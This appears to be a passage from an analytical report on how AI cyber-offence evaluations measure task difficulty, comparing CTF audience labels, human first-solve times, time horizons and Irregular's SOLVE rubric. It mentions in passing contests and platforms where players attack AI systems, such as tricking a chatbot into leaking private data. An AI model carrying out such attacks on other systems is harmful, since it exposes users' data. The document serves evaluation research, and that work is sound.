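OpenAI has tested several models on all three levels, so its results show whether scores fall as the audience becomes more advanced. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the figures for o1-preview and o1. The GPT-4o figures come from that model's system card, published a few months earlier.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
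|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

All three models did much better on the high-school tasks than on the rest. Scores on the collegiate and professional tasks barely followed the expected order. GPT-4o did slightly better on professional tasks, o1 did equally well on both, and only o1-preview did worse on professional tasks, dropping from 25% to 16%.

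That drop may be due to chance. OpenAI used "over a hundred" challenges in total and doesn't say how many were in each group. If the groups were equal, each had about 35 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two success rates, a measure of how much it would vary from one selection of tasks to another, is then:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 35 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 35) ≈ 0.096

This is 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 9-point drop. An uneven split would hardly make the comparison more reliable, because the smaller group's results would be noisier. The gap between high-school and collegiate tasks is more reliable. For o1, it is 33 points, more than three times its standard error of about 10.

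The two o1 models also scored very differently on the collegiate tasks, at 25% and 13%, but only 3 points apart on the professional ones. OpenAI attributes the gap between the models largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. How much easier the collegiate tasks look therefore depends on which model is tested.

OpenAI's selection of tasks affects the comparison too. For the collegiate and professional groups, it accepted only challenges that required at least two exploitation steps and couldn't be solved by copying a textbook example. An in-house expert checked this by hand. OpenAI waived these requirements for the high-school group, which it didn't use to assess risk. The filter removed the easiest collegiate and professional tasks, which probably narrowed the gap between those two groups in the table and widened the gap between them and the high-school group.

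OpenAI's percentages also can't be compared directly with AISI's, because OpenAI gave its models 12 attempts at each task and AISI allowed only three. Even on tasks made for the same audience, a model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would complete about 46% of the tasks in 12 attempts, but only about 14% in three.

OpenAI's next few system cards, including those for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in 2025, still gave results for all three groups, but some later cards give only the professional results. Focusing on the tasks most relevant to risk is sensible, but readers of those cards can't compare a model's professional score with its scores on the other two groups, so they have only the label "professional" to indicate how hard the tasks are.

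### CAIBench's five levels

CAIBench, the 2025 collection of tests whose attack-defence matches came up earlier, has a more detailed version of the audience scale. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues define five levels by the people who should be able to handle the tasks. They then apply the levels to 38 tasks that they describe as coming from Cybench, 35 of which appear in Cybench's own list. The table combines their levels for these 35 tasks with the first solve times that Zhang and colleagues collected:

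| CAIBench level | Audience | Tasks | Median first solve time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | Beginners or high school students | 7 | 7 min | 2 min – 1 h 15 min |
| Easy | Novices who know the basics | 7 | 20 min | 9 min – 2 h 3 min |
| Medium | Undergraduate and graduate students | 9 | 1 h | 5 min – 2 h 12 min |
| Hard or Very Hard | Working professionals, or elite researchers and competitors | 12 | 3 h 45 min | 29 min – 24 h 54 min |

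Zhang and colleagues call all 35 tasks professional-level. By CAIBench's definitions, 23 of them are for people below that level, including seven that are for beginners or high school students.

Because of this disagreement, the same test result can make a model sound like a weak professional or a fairly good high school student. In the main Cybench experiment, o1-preview solved four tasks: Loot Stash, Packed Away, Dynastic and Primary Knowledge. Zhang and colleagues could report this as solving 10% of a set of professional-level tasks. But CAIBench labels all four Very Easy, so it would be equally accurate to report that o1-preview solved four of the seven tasks for beginners and none of the harder ones.

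The first solve times suggest that CAIBench's levels put the tasks in a sensible order on the whole. The median roughly triples from one row to the next, although the ranges overlap a lot. But the times can't confirm that each level suits its stated audience. For the Hack The Box tasks, Zhang and colleagues took the fastest time among the eight teams that solved every challenge, in a contest with 4,493 teams. A task that takes one of those eight teams seven minutes might take a high school student who has just started an afternoon, or the student might never finish it.

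The source of the Very Easy level may explain part of the disagreement. All seven Very Easy tasks come from Hack The Box, which also rates its challenges on five levels and calls the lowest Very Easy. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues may have kept Hack The Box's ratings for these tasks and added their own descriptions of the audience. If so, a label that Hack The Box chose for its own players became a claim about high school students, though no one had tested the tasks on them.

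Some CAIBench entries also misdescribe their tasks. CAIBench describes Delulu as basic cryptography, but Cybench classifies it as binary exploitation. CAIBench describes SOP as a way around the same-origin policy, a security rule in web browsers, but Cybench classifies it as reverse engineering. For Back to the Past, CAIBench lists "time-based analysis" and "historical data", but the player has to find a secret in an old version of some code that someone had tried to delete. These descriptions seem to follow the tasks' titles, which makes it less likely that the raters solved each task before choosing its level.

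CAIBench also includes two picoCTF challenges in a separate set of basic tasks. One is labeled Very Easy. The other, reverse engineering a Python program, is labeled Easy, one level above the seven Very Easy tasks from Cybench. Under the three-level translation, a high-school task would be rated harder than seven professional ones. When Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested GPT-5, it solved 28% of the Cybench tasks but not this picoCTF task.

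### Three tasks side by side

Three tasks from different competitions show how far the labels can differ. Delulu is from Hack The Box's 2024 contest, Skilift is from GlacierCTF 2023, and Robust CBC is from SekaiCTF 2022. Skilift and Robust CBC are both cryptography tasks.

| | Delulu | Skilift | Robust CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFtime weight | 26.26 (average of Hack The Box's events) | 52.57 (2025 edition) | 25 at most (first edition) |
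| First solve time | 1 h 15 min | 5 min | 24 h 54 min |
| Level in Cybench | Professional | Professional | Professional |
| Level in CAIBench | Very Easy | Medium | Hard or Very Hard |

The weights are only rough guides to these events. Those for Delulu and Skilift come from other events by the same organisers, and SekaiCTF's could be no higher than 25 because CTFtime caps the weight of new events. Even so, ranking the tasks by weight would put Skilift first and Robust CBC last, the reverse of their order by first solve time. Robust CBC took longer to solve than any other task in Cybench, but it comes from what was apparently SekaiCTF's first edition, when the cap applied.

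Robust CBC is the hardest of the three tasks by both CAIBench's levels and the first solve times, but the two measures rank the other two differently. The fastest recorded solve took 75 minutes for Delulu and five minutes for Skilift, yet CAIBench places Delulu two levels lower. CAIBench's level may be wrong, because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues seem to have misunderstood what kind of task Delulu is. The 75 minutes may also be misleading, because it is the best time among only eight teams, any of which may have begun with other tasks, and another team may have solved Delulu much sooner. Skilift's time is more reliable because it comes from an automatic announcement of the first solve.

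Only the professional label is the same for all three tasks, and it is the least informative because it doesn't distinguish a task that took five minutes from one that took more than a day.

An organiser's own label can also conflict with the audience label. HKCERT rated its challenge MOTP "easy". The player finds a username and password in the supplied files, then exploits a programming error to get past a check for one-time codes. Zhang and colleagues count it as professional-level, with a first solve time of 52 minutes. Both labels may be right, since a task can be easy for people who enter a demanding contest.

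However, MOTP's "easy" label agrees with its fairly short first solve time partly because Zhang and colleagues used the label to estimate that time. HKCERT released a second group of challenges 4 hours into the contest and announced the first solves at 4 hours and 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues did not know which group MOTP belonged to. They assumed it was the second, partly because HKCERT had called the task easy, and arrived at 52 minutes. If MOTP had been available from the start, its first solve time would be nearly six times as long.

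### Why the audience doesn't determine a task's difficulty

An audience label describes the typical person a competition was meant for, but organisers have good reasons to include tasks that don't suit that person. A contest needs some easy tasks, because most teams will be disappointed if they solve nothing, and a few very hard ones to separate the top teams. First solve times range from 2 minutes to just over 6 hours for the 17 tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from Hack The Box's contest, and from 11 minutes to almost 6 hours for the eight they took from SekaiCTF 2023.

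Ranges this wide are bound to overlap, even between competitions for different audiences. The average picoCTF task can be much easier than the average SekaiCTF task while many picoCTF tasks are harder than SekaiCTF's warm-up tasks. Translating a single label correctly would require knowing where the task stands within its own competition, which can't be determined from the audience.

CAIBench's levels suggest that even professional competitions differ in difficulty. Eight of the 11 SekaiCTF tasks it shares with Cybench are Hard or Very Hard, compared with two of the 15 from Hack The Box and two of the eight from GlacierCTF. A benchmark that took its professional tasks mostly from SekaiCTF would be much harder than one that took them mostly from Hack The Box, even though both could use the same name for their level.

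A competition's participants may also differ from its intended audience. Most picoCTF participants are not school students, so a picoCTF solve rate is not a high-school solve rate, even though the tasks count as high-school level.

AI evaluators usually select only some of a competition's tasks, and their criteria can conflict. OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues both call their sets professional, but OpenAI excluded simple tasks from its set. Zhang and colleagues wanted Cybench to cover as wide a range of difficulty as possible, so they included tasks that a strong team could finish in a few minutes. o1-preview solved 16% of OpenAI's set and 10% of Cybench, but this doesn't mean that Cybench is harder, because OpenAI allowed 12 attempts with up to 60 rounds of tool use each, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed a single attempt with 15 rounds.

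### When the translation is still useful

A competition's intended audience is a reasonable guide to the average difficulty of a large set of tasks when the audiences being compared are very different. AISI and OpenAI both found that AI models in 2024 did much better on high-school tasks than on university ones, even though the two organisations tested different models, allowed different numbers of attempts and used at least partly different tasks. So a model that fails most of a broad selection of picoCTF tasks will probably also fail most tasks from a contest for professionals. But solving a few professional tasks doesn't show that a model can solve most picoCTF tasks, because those few may have been warm-ups.

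A competition's intended audience also helps people decide where to look for tasks. Zhang and colleagues needed some tasks that the AI models of 2024 could not solve, and a contest for professionals was a sensible place to find them. The best model solved only 17.5% of the tasks, and every task it solved had a first solve time of 11 minutes or less. Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by its first solve time, so their choice of tasks did not depend on "professional" being an exact level.

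Teachers can use the audience in a similar way. If a competition is for school students, its organisers have probably thought about what the players know and which software they have. picoCTF's organisers, for example, want its teaching challenges to work in a browser. A teacher would still need to try the individual tasks before class, but is more likely to find suitable ones at picoCTF than at SekaiCTF.

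Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion about AI results by describing them exactly, which takes only one more line. For example, an evaluator could replace "o1-preview solved 10% of professional-level tasks" with "o1-preview solved 4 of 40 Cybench tasks in a single attempt at each. All four came from Hack The Box's 2024 contest, and the longest had taken the fastest recorded human team 11 minutes."

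## Can human solve times serve as a common scale?

Published solve times do not form a common scale that could replace labels such as Easy or professional, because the people who collect them measure different things. Some record the time of the fastest of several thousand teams, others record that of an average solver or a paid professional, and many figures are estimates that nobody has checked by timing a person. Two of these methods can give times for the same challenge that differ more than tenfold. Solve times work reasonably well for ranking tasks when they all come from one contest and one method.

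### Why evaluators want to use minutes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, popularized the idea. In 2025 it compared how long software tasks take human experts with how often AI models complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete most ten-minute tasks and fail most ten-hour ones.

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Sean Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, gives the basic formula:

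P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

θ is the ability of the person or model, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Exam designers normally estimate β from test results. METR used human time instead, so each model's ability can be expressed in minutes.

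In a later post, Peters argues that such a number is useful mainly because outsiders understand it. A policymaker who has never heard of a 400-point CSAW challenge can still grasp that a model completes six-minute hacking tasks half the time. However, any error in the human times carries over to the result. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every model's horizon will also be half its correct length.

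### Cybench's first solve times

Cybench, the set of 40 tasks that its creators call professional-level, has the best-documented human times of any public CTF benchmark. They range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues took them from the records of four competitions, which they had to read in different ways:

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first solve times |
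|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Best time among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCERT's contest | 2 | Over 500 | Announcements written by the organisers |

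The Hack The Box times can be too long because, as with Delulu, another team may have been faster. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that Hack The Box had released its challenges in stages, so they measured every solve time from the start of the competition. Any challenges released later would look harder than they were. At HKCERT, the organisers announced after 32 minutes that ten teams had solved Back to the Past. Zhang and colleagues use 32 minutes as its first solve time, although the first of those teams presumably finished earlier.

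Despite these flaws, the times predicted fairly well which tasks AI models could solve in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without hints. At least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and no attempt succeeded on a task with a longer time.

The 11-minute limit applied only to the setup used by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model could take 15 steps per task and remembered only the last three. In a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 100 steps and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. Hints also raised the limit. When Zhang and colleagues split tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contained the login details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured the flag in a task that had taken the first human team 2 hours and 3 minutes. The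 human teams didn't get these questions, so their time doesn't measure the difficulty of the easier version.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving more credit for longer tasks, using the base-2 logarithm of the first solve time as the weight. The shortest task, at 2 minutes, then counts as 1 and the longest as about 10.5, whereas weighting by the solve time itself would make the longest count 747 times as much as the shortest. With the logarithmic weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 17.5% to 8.4%. A logarithm treats the step from 10 to 20 minutes as equal to the step from 5 to 10 hours. That is a reasonable judgement about difficulty, but it can't be derived from the solve times alone.

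Cybench is now too easy to distinguish between the best models. According to Peters, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on the first attempt. *CT0* (October 2026), a paper on a specialised security model, reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges within three attempts. The paper's main comparison therefore counts 171 smaller steps within the challenges and allows only one attempt at each.

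Evaluators also use different versions of Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what AI hacking agents cost to run, lists 39 challenges in the full set, whereas Zhang and colleagues published 40. A model that solves 27 challenges in a 33-challenge subset scores 82%, but it would score 68% on the original 40 if it failed the other seven. Readers also can't tell from a percentage how long people took to complete the tasks the model solved, unless evaluators publish results for each task.

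### The fastest team and the typical solver

Empties, a cryptography challenge at ASIS CTF 2025, shows how far apart two honest solve times can be. The player receives 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing program, and has to recover the secret key. The program hides the key by adding random noise to each signature, but the noise contains more zeros than ones, so a player who combines enough data can work out the key. Reworr and colleagues give these figures for the human teams:

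- **Fastest solve:** 25 minutes
- **Median solve:** 5 hours 52 minutes
- **Mean solve:** 8 hours 6 minutes
- **Teams that solved it:** 32 of the 368 that solved at least one challenge in the contest

The median solver of Empties took 14 times as long as the fastest. That median covers only the teams that solved it, and more than 90% of the 368 active teams never did, so there is no median time for all teams. An evaluator could accurately describe Empties as a 25-minute task, a six-hour task or a task that most teams can't do.

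GPT-5 solved Empties in 35 minutes with two requests, slower than the best team but ten times faster than the median solver. The human times start when the task was published, but the 35 minutes appears to be the time the model spent working, so the comparison probably overstates GPT-5's relative speed.

### Why larger and stronger fields have shorter first solve times

A first solve time depends on how many teams compete, even if the challenge stays the same. Suppose that 1% of all teams would solve a challenge in 30 minutes, 9% in 2 hours and 40% in 6 hours, while the remaining half would never solve it. If the teams at a contest are a random selection, the first solve time has these probabilities:

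| Number of teams | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The most likely first solve time is 2 hours with ten teams, but with 1,000 teams the first solve almost certainly takes 30 minutes. The typical solver needs 6 hours in both cases, because most teams that can solve the challenge are slow.

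A stronger field has the same effect as a larger one. If 10% of teams, rather than 1%, could solve the challenge within 30 minutes, a contest with ten teams would have a 65% chance of a first solve in that time, about the same as a contest with 100 teams at the 1% rate.

Of the contests in Cybench, Hack The Box's had more than five times as many teams as GlacierCTF, which should shorten its first solve times. But Zhang and colleagues could use only eight of the Hack The Box teams, which lengthens the times. Because these effects oppose each other, no one can tell from the published times whether a one-hour Hack The Box task is harder or easier than a one-hour GlacierCTF task.

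A fixed conversion factor between fast and slow solvers would help, but such a factor probably doesn't exist. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how a beginner learned to solve CTF challenges with AI, lists mean solve times by level of experience:

| Challenge | Beginners | Intermediate players | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 3.0 h | 1.69 h | 0.62 h |
| Nokia | 5.12 h | 1.67 h | 1.0 h |
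| Cyber-Gateway | No data | 0.95 h | 0.1 h |

Intermediate players took 1.7 times as long as experts on Nokia, 2.7 times as long on CorpoFeed and 9.5 times as long on Cyber-Gateway. They took about the same time on Nokia as on CorpoFeed, whereas beginners took two hours longer on Nokia. The exact ratios are unreliable because the groups were small and two of the three expert figures seem to come from a single person. The true ratios probably still differ, since expertise speeds up some tasks much more than others.

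### When does the clock start?

A team that joins a contest on its second day and solves a challenge in ten minutes may have a recorded solve time of more than 24 hours. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in which players attacked AI systems, for example by tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, measured how long each of the 217 active teams took to solve its first challenge, using two clocks:

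| Time to first solve | Teams, timed from the start of the event | Teams, timed from their first launch of a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 40 | 158 |
| 1–2 hours | 11 | 15 |
| 2–6 hours | 37 | 21 |
| 6–12 hours | 18 | 5 |
| 12–24 hours | 43 | 7 |
| Over 24 hours | 68 | 11 |

The median was 13.6 hours by the first clock and 19 minutes by the second. Bozdemir and colleagues attribute the difference to time zones and to when people were free to play. Starting the clock at the first launch is clearly better for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out any thinking the team did beforehand, and the clock keeps running if the players go to bed.

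The choice of clock probably matters less for the fastest team than for the others, because the first team to solve a challenge has usually started it early. For Empties, the 25 minutes may therefore be close to actual working time, while the median of almost six hours includes time that teams spent asleep or on other challenges. Part of the 14-fold gap may be time when teams weren't working on Empties, but it is impossible to tell how much from the public figures.

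On a platform that never closes, the waiting can last for months. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, list human results for challenges on Crucible, a practice platform for attacking AI systems:

| Challenge | People who tried it | Solve rate | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pieceofcake | 10 | 90% | 0.5 h |
| canadianeh | 26 | 38% | 5.9 h |
| bear4 | 180 | 82% | 41.6 h |
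| brig1 | 90 | 6% | 2,439.9 h |

The challenge bear4 is seven times as hard as canadianeh by solve time but much easier by solve rate, because four out of five people solved it. The average solve time for brig1 is over 100 days, which can hardly be continuous work. Dawson and colleagues don't define human solve time in their main text, but it evidently includes time when people weren't working on the challenge.

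An average is also sensitive to a few extreme values. If the figure for bear4 covers its 148 solvers, their times add up to about 6,157 hours. One person who returned to the challenge after 250 days could account for almost all of that, with the other 147 each finishing in an hour. That person would barely change the median. The shorter average for canadianeh may also partly reflect who tried it, since only 26 people did and only the ten who solved it have a solve time.

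### Peters's attempt to put five datasets on one scale

Peters applied METR's method to hacking in mid-2025. No single dataset had both very short and very long tasks, so Peters combined five:

| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Estimates, after doing some by hand |
| NL2Bash (instructions to turn into commands) | 162 | 4 seconds – 4 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
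| InterCode-CTF (picoCTF) | 100 | 10 seconds – 10 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| NYU CTF Bench (CSAW) | 50 | 2 minutes – 6 hours | Estimates with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes – 25 hours | First solve times |

Only 40 of the 552 tasks, or 7%, had times taken from competition records. Peters produced most of the other times by estimating a few by hand, asking Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to estimate more, reviewing its answers and repeating the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and relied more on the AI as the tasks became longer. The original plan was to collect solve times from the competitions' websites, but most of the old sites had disappeared or were inaccessible, and the datasets' creators didn't reply.

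The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months. METR's figure for software engineering was about an hour. Peters suggested that hacking may suit AI less well, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without any useful error message. The human times probably also contributed to the gap, because METR timed professional programmers it hired, whereas Cybench's times came from the fastest teams in international contests.

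A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the same problem, objecting that first solve times are the fastest in a group, not what an expert would typically need, and so aren't comparable with other human times. Peters agreed and added that first solve times had been the main reference point for the other CTF estimates. This could explain much of the gap to METR's result.

The objection therefore applies to all 190 CTF tasks, since Peters estimated the picoCTF and CSAW tasks by comparing them with Cybench. If typical experts took 14 times as long as the fastest team, as the median solver of Empties did, a six-minute horizon would become 84 minutes and the gap between hacking and software engineering would vanish. One challenge is far too little evidence for such a correction, especially when its median includes waiting, but it shows that the choice of human benchmark could change the horizon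 by more than this gap.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. Lengthening every human time by the same factor lengthens all the horizons but leaves the doubling time unchanged. If only the CTF tasks need correcting, though, the gap between their times and those of the short terminal commands widens. Newer models, which solve more of the longer tasks, would then have their horizons lengthened more than older ones, and progress would look faster.

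AI estimates of solve times can also reintroduce the old difficulty labels. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from the performance of AI models, includes a prompt that asks an AI to estimate how long Cybench tasks take. The prompt describes the human solver as a researcher with solid CTF experience and standard tools, which is more precise than "expert" alone. But it also gives reference points, including 5–10 hours for "expert challenges with complex attack chains". If an AI classifies a task as expert-level and then uses that range as its estimate, it has converted a label into a time without measuring how long the task takes.

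### Lyptus Research's ten professionals

Peters's project led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that tried to solve the main problem by involving security professionals. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters describes Lyptus's 2026 study as grounded in work with ten of them. Lyptus's advertisement for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered to pay them for time data on tasks matched to their skills.

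Matching tasks to skills is sensible, but it means the times describe people who already work in the right field. An average security professional given a random task would probably take longer. With only ten people across several fields, few can have attempted any one task, so a single unusually quick person could shift its time considerably.

The results put AI far ahead of Peters's first estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

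The rise from six minutes to three hours is thirtyfold and took less than a year. At Lyptus Research's own trend of doubling every 5.7 months, six minutes would become only about 26 after a full year. Most of the rise more likely came from differences in how the two studies measured than from progress much faster than that trend. Lyptus Research used professionals' times rather than those of the fastest teams, and Peters had stopped each model after 15 or 25 uses of its tools.

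The token limit can change the result by hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, with ten million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to repeat the failed tasks with the original limit.

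### AISI's timed experts

AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow hacking tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It says these estimates could be too high or too low. In its May 2026 results, it also notes that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed. AISI still considers timing humans a more objective way to measure difficulty than the alternatives.

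The evidence is weakest for the six tasks of eight hours or more, which few experts have attempted under timed conditions. These tasks matter most for the newest models, which solve nearly all the shorter ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the best models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it makes each one look weaker than it is.

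AISI reports the task length that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peters and Lyptus Research use 50%. The stricter standard always gives a shorter horizon, by an amount that depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, two doublings take the odds from 4 to 1 (80%) to 1 to 1 (50%). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a three-hour result by Lyptus Research's standard would be 45 minutes by AISI's.

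The two organisations agree more closely on how fast models are improving than on how capable they are. In February 2026 AISI estimated that its 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

Predictions about a single task depend on the level of the human solve time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and an evaluator wants to predict whether it can solve Empties. The evaluator would predict that the model will probably succeed if the human time is the fastest team's 25 minutes, but probably fail if it is the median solver's 5 hours and 52 minutes. The prediction is meaningful only if the time for Empties comes from the same kind of person, and was measured in the same way, as the times used to calculate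 the model's horizon.

An evaluator could collect comparable solve times by giving every task to similar professionals, starting the clock when each person opens it, and setting a time limit. People who run out of time should stay in the results as "longer than the limit". If six out of ten finish, the evaluator can still calculate the median. If only four finish, the evaluator knows only that the median exceeds the limit, and reporting that is more honest than averaging the four successful times. The obstacle is the cost of labor, since ten professionals could spend up to 120 hours on AISI's longest task alone.

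## Can a scoring rubric or shared competitors link the scales?

A scoring rubric or a shared competitor could put tasks from different contests on one scale, but nobody has shown that either method works well for CTF challenges. Irregular's rubric, SOLVE, predicted results quite well for 16 challenges, but all of them came from one competition. Anthropic's Claude entered several contests in 2025 and did far better at picoCTF than at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, but its results don't reliably rank contests that are closer in difficulty.

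### How SOLVE turns judgements into a number

Irregular published version 0.5 of SOLVE in February 2025 and used it that month while helping to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who knows the intended solution scores a challenge from 0 to 10 on each of four components: code analysis, vulnerability discovery, exploit development and expert knowledge. Most of these scores combine several smaller ones. For code analysis, the evaluator considers how readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach. For exploit development, the evaluator rates the attack separately from the routine code that delivers it.

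A "smooth maximum" then combines the four marks. The result stays close to the highest mark but rises a little if the others are high too. Irregular gives a formula for this in its 2026 description of SOLVE+, an extended version, and Irregular states that the original score uses the same method:

score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the n marks. Subtracting n − 1 ensures that a component marked 0 adds nothing, because e⁰ is 1. Marks of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two marks of 3.0 combine to 3.7. Four marks of 10 would give 11.4, so the original version, whose scale ends at 10, presumably caps the result.

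A score below 4.0 is Easy, meaning a newcomer to security research could solve the challenge. Medium starts at 4.0 and is for experienced researchers. Hard starts at 7.0 and Expert at 9.0.

Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes one challenge, Spell Bound, in enough detail to try the formula on it. The player has to forge digital signatures that a server will accept, without knowing the secret keys. Irregular calls the challenge expert-tier but doesn't publish its marks, so the marks in this table are only illustrative:

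| Component | What the player faces in Spell Bound | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | The source code is available, but it has misleading function names and hides the mathematics in long, varying formulas | 7 |
| Vulnerability discovery | The unusual signature scheme is equivalent to a simpler one with a known weakness | 8 |
| Exploit development | Two very large calculations must finish within two minutes, using 256 MB of memory | 8 |
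| Expert knowledge | The player needs number theory and a poorly documented research program | 9 |

The score is ln(e⁷ + e⁸ + e⁸ + e⁹ − 3), or about 9.6, in the Expert band. A stricter evaluator who gave every component one mark less would get 8.6, which is Hard. Two competent people could therefore agree on what makes Spell Bound difficult and still label it differently.

Very different challenges can also receive similar scores. A challenge marked 9 for expert knowledge and 0 for everything else scores 9.0, and one with four marks of 8 scores 9.4. A specialist might solve the first in minutes, while the second would be a lot of work for anyone.

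### What the DownUnderCTF test showed

Irregular scored 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023 and compared the scores with the authors' labels and the players' results. It measured the agreement with R², the coefficient of determination, which is based on how far the points on a graph lie from the best straight line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

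If every point is on the line, R² is 1. If the line predicts no better than guessing the average every time, R² is 0. Irregular found these values, using logarithms for the number of teams and the first solve time:

| Measures compared | R² |
|---|---|
| SOLVE score and authors' label | 0.79 |
| SOLVE score and number of teams that solved the challenge | 0.83 |
| SOLVE score and first solve time | 0.72 |
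| Number of teams and first solve time | 0.88 |

With an R² of 0.83, the typical error in predicting the number of teams is about 41% of the error from always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.83) is 0.41. The rule of thumb for converting between SAT and ACT scores is a correlation of at least 0.866, which corresponds to an R² of 0.75. SOLVE is above that R² for the authors' labels and the number of teams, and slightly below it for first solve time.

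Irregular uses the 0.88 as a ceiling because it doesn't expect a prediction to agree with either result better than the two results agree with each other. The true ceiling may be a little higher. If both results reflect the same underlying difficulty, with independent random errors of similar size, a perfect measure of difficulty would reach about 0.94 with each.

Sixteen challenges are too few to estimate these R² values precisely. By the usual formula for a random sample, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.94 for the estimate of 0.83, and from about 0.37 to 0.90 for the estimate of 0.72. It is therefore unclear whether SOLVE predicts the number of teams better than it predicts first solve time.

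Irregular's choice of challenges also affects R². According to DownUnderCTF's *Infra Writeup 2023* (2023), the contest had 68 challenges, so Irregular scored fewer than a quarter of them. It chose ones with a wide range of difficulty, which makes R² higher. If the scores had been half as spread out and the typical error had stayed the same, R² would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.55. SOLVE would therefore distinguish a beginner's task from a very hard one much better than it distinguishes two Medium tasks.

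Irregular names three clear outliers (pyny, vrooom vroom and 0day blog) and attributes them partly to flaws in the current formulas. It doesn't mention whether the people who scored the challenges had seen the authors' labels, which are public. If they had, copying could explain some of the agreement with those labels.

The biggest limitation for translating between scales is that all 16 challenges come from one contest. Higher SOLVE scores went with fewer solves among the same teams, but that doesn't establish that a DownUnderCTF challenge that scores 5 is as hard as a picoCTF or SekaiCTF challenge that scores 5. Irregular designed SOLVE for such comparisons but hasn't published a test of them.

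The scores may depend on which challenges an evaluator is used to, since Irregular acknowledges that evaluators usually judge complexity by comparing challenges with one another. Someone scoring a set of school challenges might give its most complicated flaw a 5, while someone used to PlaidCTF's harder challenges might give the same flaw a 2. To check for this, Irregular could mix challenges from several contests, remove their names and have several people score each one.

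### Which tasks the rubric can cover

Version 0.5 applies only to challenges that give the player the code and require finding and exploiting a flaw. It leaves out forensics challenges and websites whose source code is hidden. Most Hack The Box machines don't fit either, because the player starts with a network address and no source code. Irregular did include reverse engineering challenges in the DownUnderCTF test and gave them 0 for vulnerability discovery, but says this sometimes led to odd results.

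SOLVE+ covers more of what happens on such a machine because Irregular added marks for gathering information, avoiding detection, manipulating people and planning the whole operation. The evaluator scores each step of an attack, combines the steps with the same formula and adds a fifth of the planning mark. For some marks, a reference table helps evaluators score consistently. In the table for the scope of a search, a single scan of a known address scores 1, and a search in which each discovery opens new places to look scores 7.

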